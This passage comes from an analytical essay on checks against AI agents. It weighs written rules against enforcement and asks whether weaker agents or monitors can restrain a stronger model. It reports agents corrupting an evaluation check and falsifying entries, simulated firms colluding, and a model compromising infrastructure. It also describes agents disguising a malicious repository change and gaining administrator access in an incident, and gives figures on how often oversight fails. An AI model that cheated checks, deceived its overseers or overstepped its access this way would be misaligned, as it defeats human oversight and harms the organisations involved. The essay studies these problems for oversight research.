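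The simulated firms were also in a much weaker position than the agents on the message board, which tried to corrupt the check they believed existed. Because of this belief, the agents held back flags they could have submitted and warned newcomers not to look at flags that might disqualify them, but they did not turn to honest work. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained at least one entry that the agent had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small tests.

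The penalty the agents expected could not have made them honest. An agent with an impossible task would fail whether it obeyed the rule or was caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by cheating. Designers who want agents to follow a rule therefore need to let them do reasonably well while obeying it, for example by giving them credit for reporting that a task is impossible.

Some unenforced rules did influence the agents. METR describes no penalty for ignoring another agent's hold or veto, yet agents often respected them. Hardin's comparison of a constitution to the rule of the road probably explains this, since agents that kept overwriting one another's files would all have got less done. When a hold became inconvenient, some agents ignored it. A written rule can apparently be enough when it helps agents do what they already want, but for the simulated firms, obeying the ban on collusion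 meant giving up profit.

OpenAI's own tests provide the best evidence that instructions can do more. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI gives one figure for the instructions and software together, so their effects can't be separated. If the instructions produced most of the reduction, written rules are much more powerful than the Cournot experiment suggests, but if the software did, the finding is about a different kind of control.

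Designers can also block forbidden acts instead of punishing them afterwards. The 2026 study *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* tried this in a simulated network of 80 agents. A language model proposed ways of influencing the agents to cooperate, and a filter rejected proposals that broke set limits, such as manipulative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the filter lowered cooperation from 0.873 to 0.770 but raised the agents' autonomy from 0.867 to 0.985. It also raised an overall score, which multiplied cooperation by autonomy, integrity and fairness, from 0.645 to 0.741. However, that score includes the qualities the filter protects, and a simpler filter did almost as well, at 0.733. The study also had no condition in which rules were only written down, so it contributes little to this dispute beyond showing that restrictions can reduce cooperation.

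On balance, the evidence clearly favours enforcement over a written ban when agents profit from breaking a rule, at least in a closed market where the monitor can see every sale. The advantage is much less certain when agents can hide their actions or attack the monitor. A written ban alone would overturn the finding if it cut severe collusion to about 6% across many models and long runs. Researchers could also announce penalties and never impose them. If the agents still behaved just as well after having time to discover the bluff, the improvement would be due to the announcement, not the enforcement.

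### Weaker agents against a stronger one

In the coalition example, six weak agents could together outweigh a strong one if none of them changed sides. No good experiment seems to have put AI agents in this position. On the message board, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol worked alongside those running on the research model, and METR reports no conflict between the two groups. Half the pairs in the Cournot experiment combined different models, but outside programs imposed the penalties, so neither firm had to restrain the other.

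The nearest substitute is research on whether a weak system can oversee a stronger one. In the 2025 paper *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues had models of different ability play four games in which one side tried to catch or outwit the other. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten points in eleven games. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if trusted models checked somewhat stronger ones, which then checked even stronger ones.

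| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberately hidden flaw in computer code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the system under oversight gets stronger. They suggest that a much weaker overseer usually fails, though its chances depend a good deal on the task and were roughly even in debate. The researchers derived the estimates from curves fitted to the results of the games, and they modeled a chain of overseers, whereas a coalition acts together. Ten overseers that each find a hidden flaw 10% of the time would together find it about 65% of the time, but only if they err independently, like Drexler's ideal critics.

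Experiments with shared resources show how hard it can be for agents to keep a common rule even when none is clearly stronger than the others. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, a 2024 simulation, Piatti and colleagues gave agents a resource, such as a stock of fish, that would run out if they took too much. Even with the best model, the resource lasted to the end in fewer than 54% of runs. Newer models may do much better, but greater ability does not guarantee cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that some models trained to reason at length cooperated less than more traditional ones in a game where agents could pay to punish free-riders. Neither study was designed to test whether several weak agents could restrain a strong one.

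Bargaining gives strong agents a further advantage. In the 2025 study *The Automated but Risky Game*, AI agents negotiated prices for buyers and sellers, and agents built on different models got significantly different results for their users. Some accepted plainly unreasonable deals. If weak agents bargain badly, a strong one could buy off members of a coalition for little. A ruler in Weingast's game can likewise buy off one group of citizens to keep it from helping the other.

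In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examined another that was probably more capable. It found a great deal that human readers would have missed in the time they had. But when it summarised how an agent had tried to slip a malicious change into a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, it failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it. OpenAI got a better result when it ran its automatic reviewer on some of the transcripts, as the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. However, OpenAI already knew that those transcripts contained serious misconduct, and a useful monitor must also avoid raising too many false alarms about honest work.

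People were in some respects the weaker party in this incident, but they eventually stopped the agents. On 27 June, before the attack, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of unusual activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, began to contain it the next day, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model. The companies could stop the agents without being better at hacking, because the agents could do nothing without computers and access that the companies could take away.

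This supports the view that a check can work between very unequal parties as long as the stronger one depends on the weaker. It was not a severe test, because METR found few signs that the agents were trying to hide from people, as opposed to automated scorers and security systems. The agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems by the time Hugging Face shut them out. If they had used that access to protect themselves, they might have been much harder to stop.

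The evidence therefore leans towards the sceptics when a single weak overseer faces a much stronger system, but the evidence on coalitions is too thin to favour either side. A better experiment would give five weaker agents and one stronger agent a shared resource, let a majority cut off any member that took too much, and allow the stronger agent to make private offers to the others. Researchers could increase the stronger agent's advantage step by step and compare five copies of one model with five different models. If the different models kept cutting off the stronger agent for taking too much as its advantage grew, the case for a society of AI systems that restrains its strongest members would be much better. If the stronger agent could regularly win over two or three of the others, people would have to rely on checks that they operate themselves.
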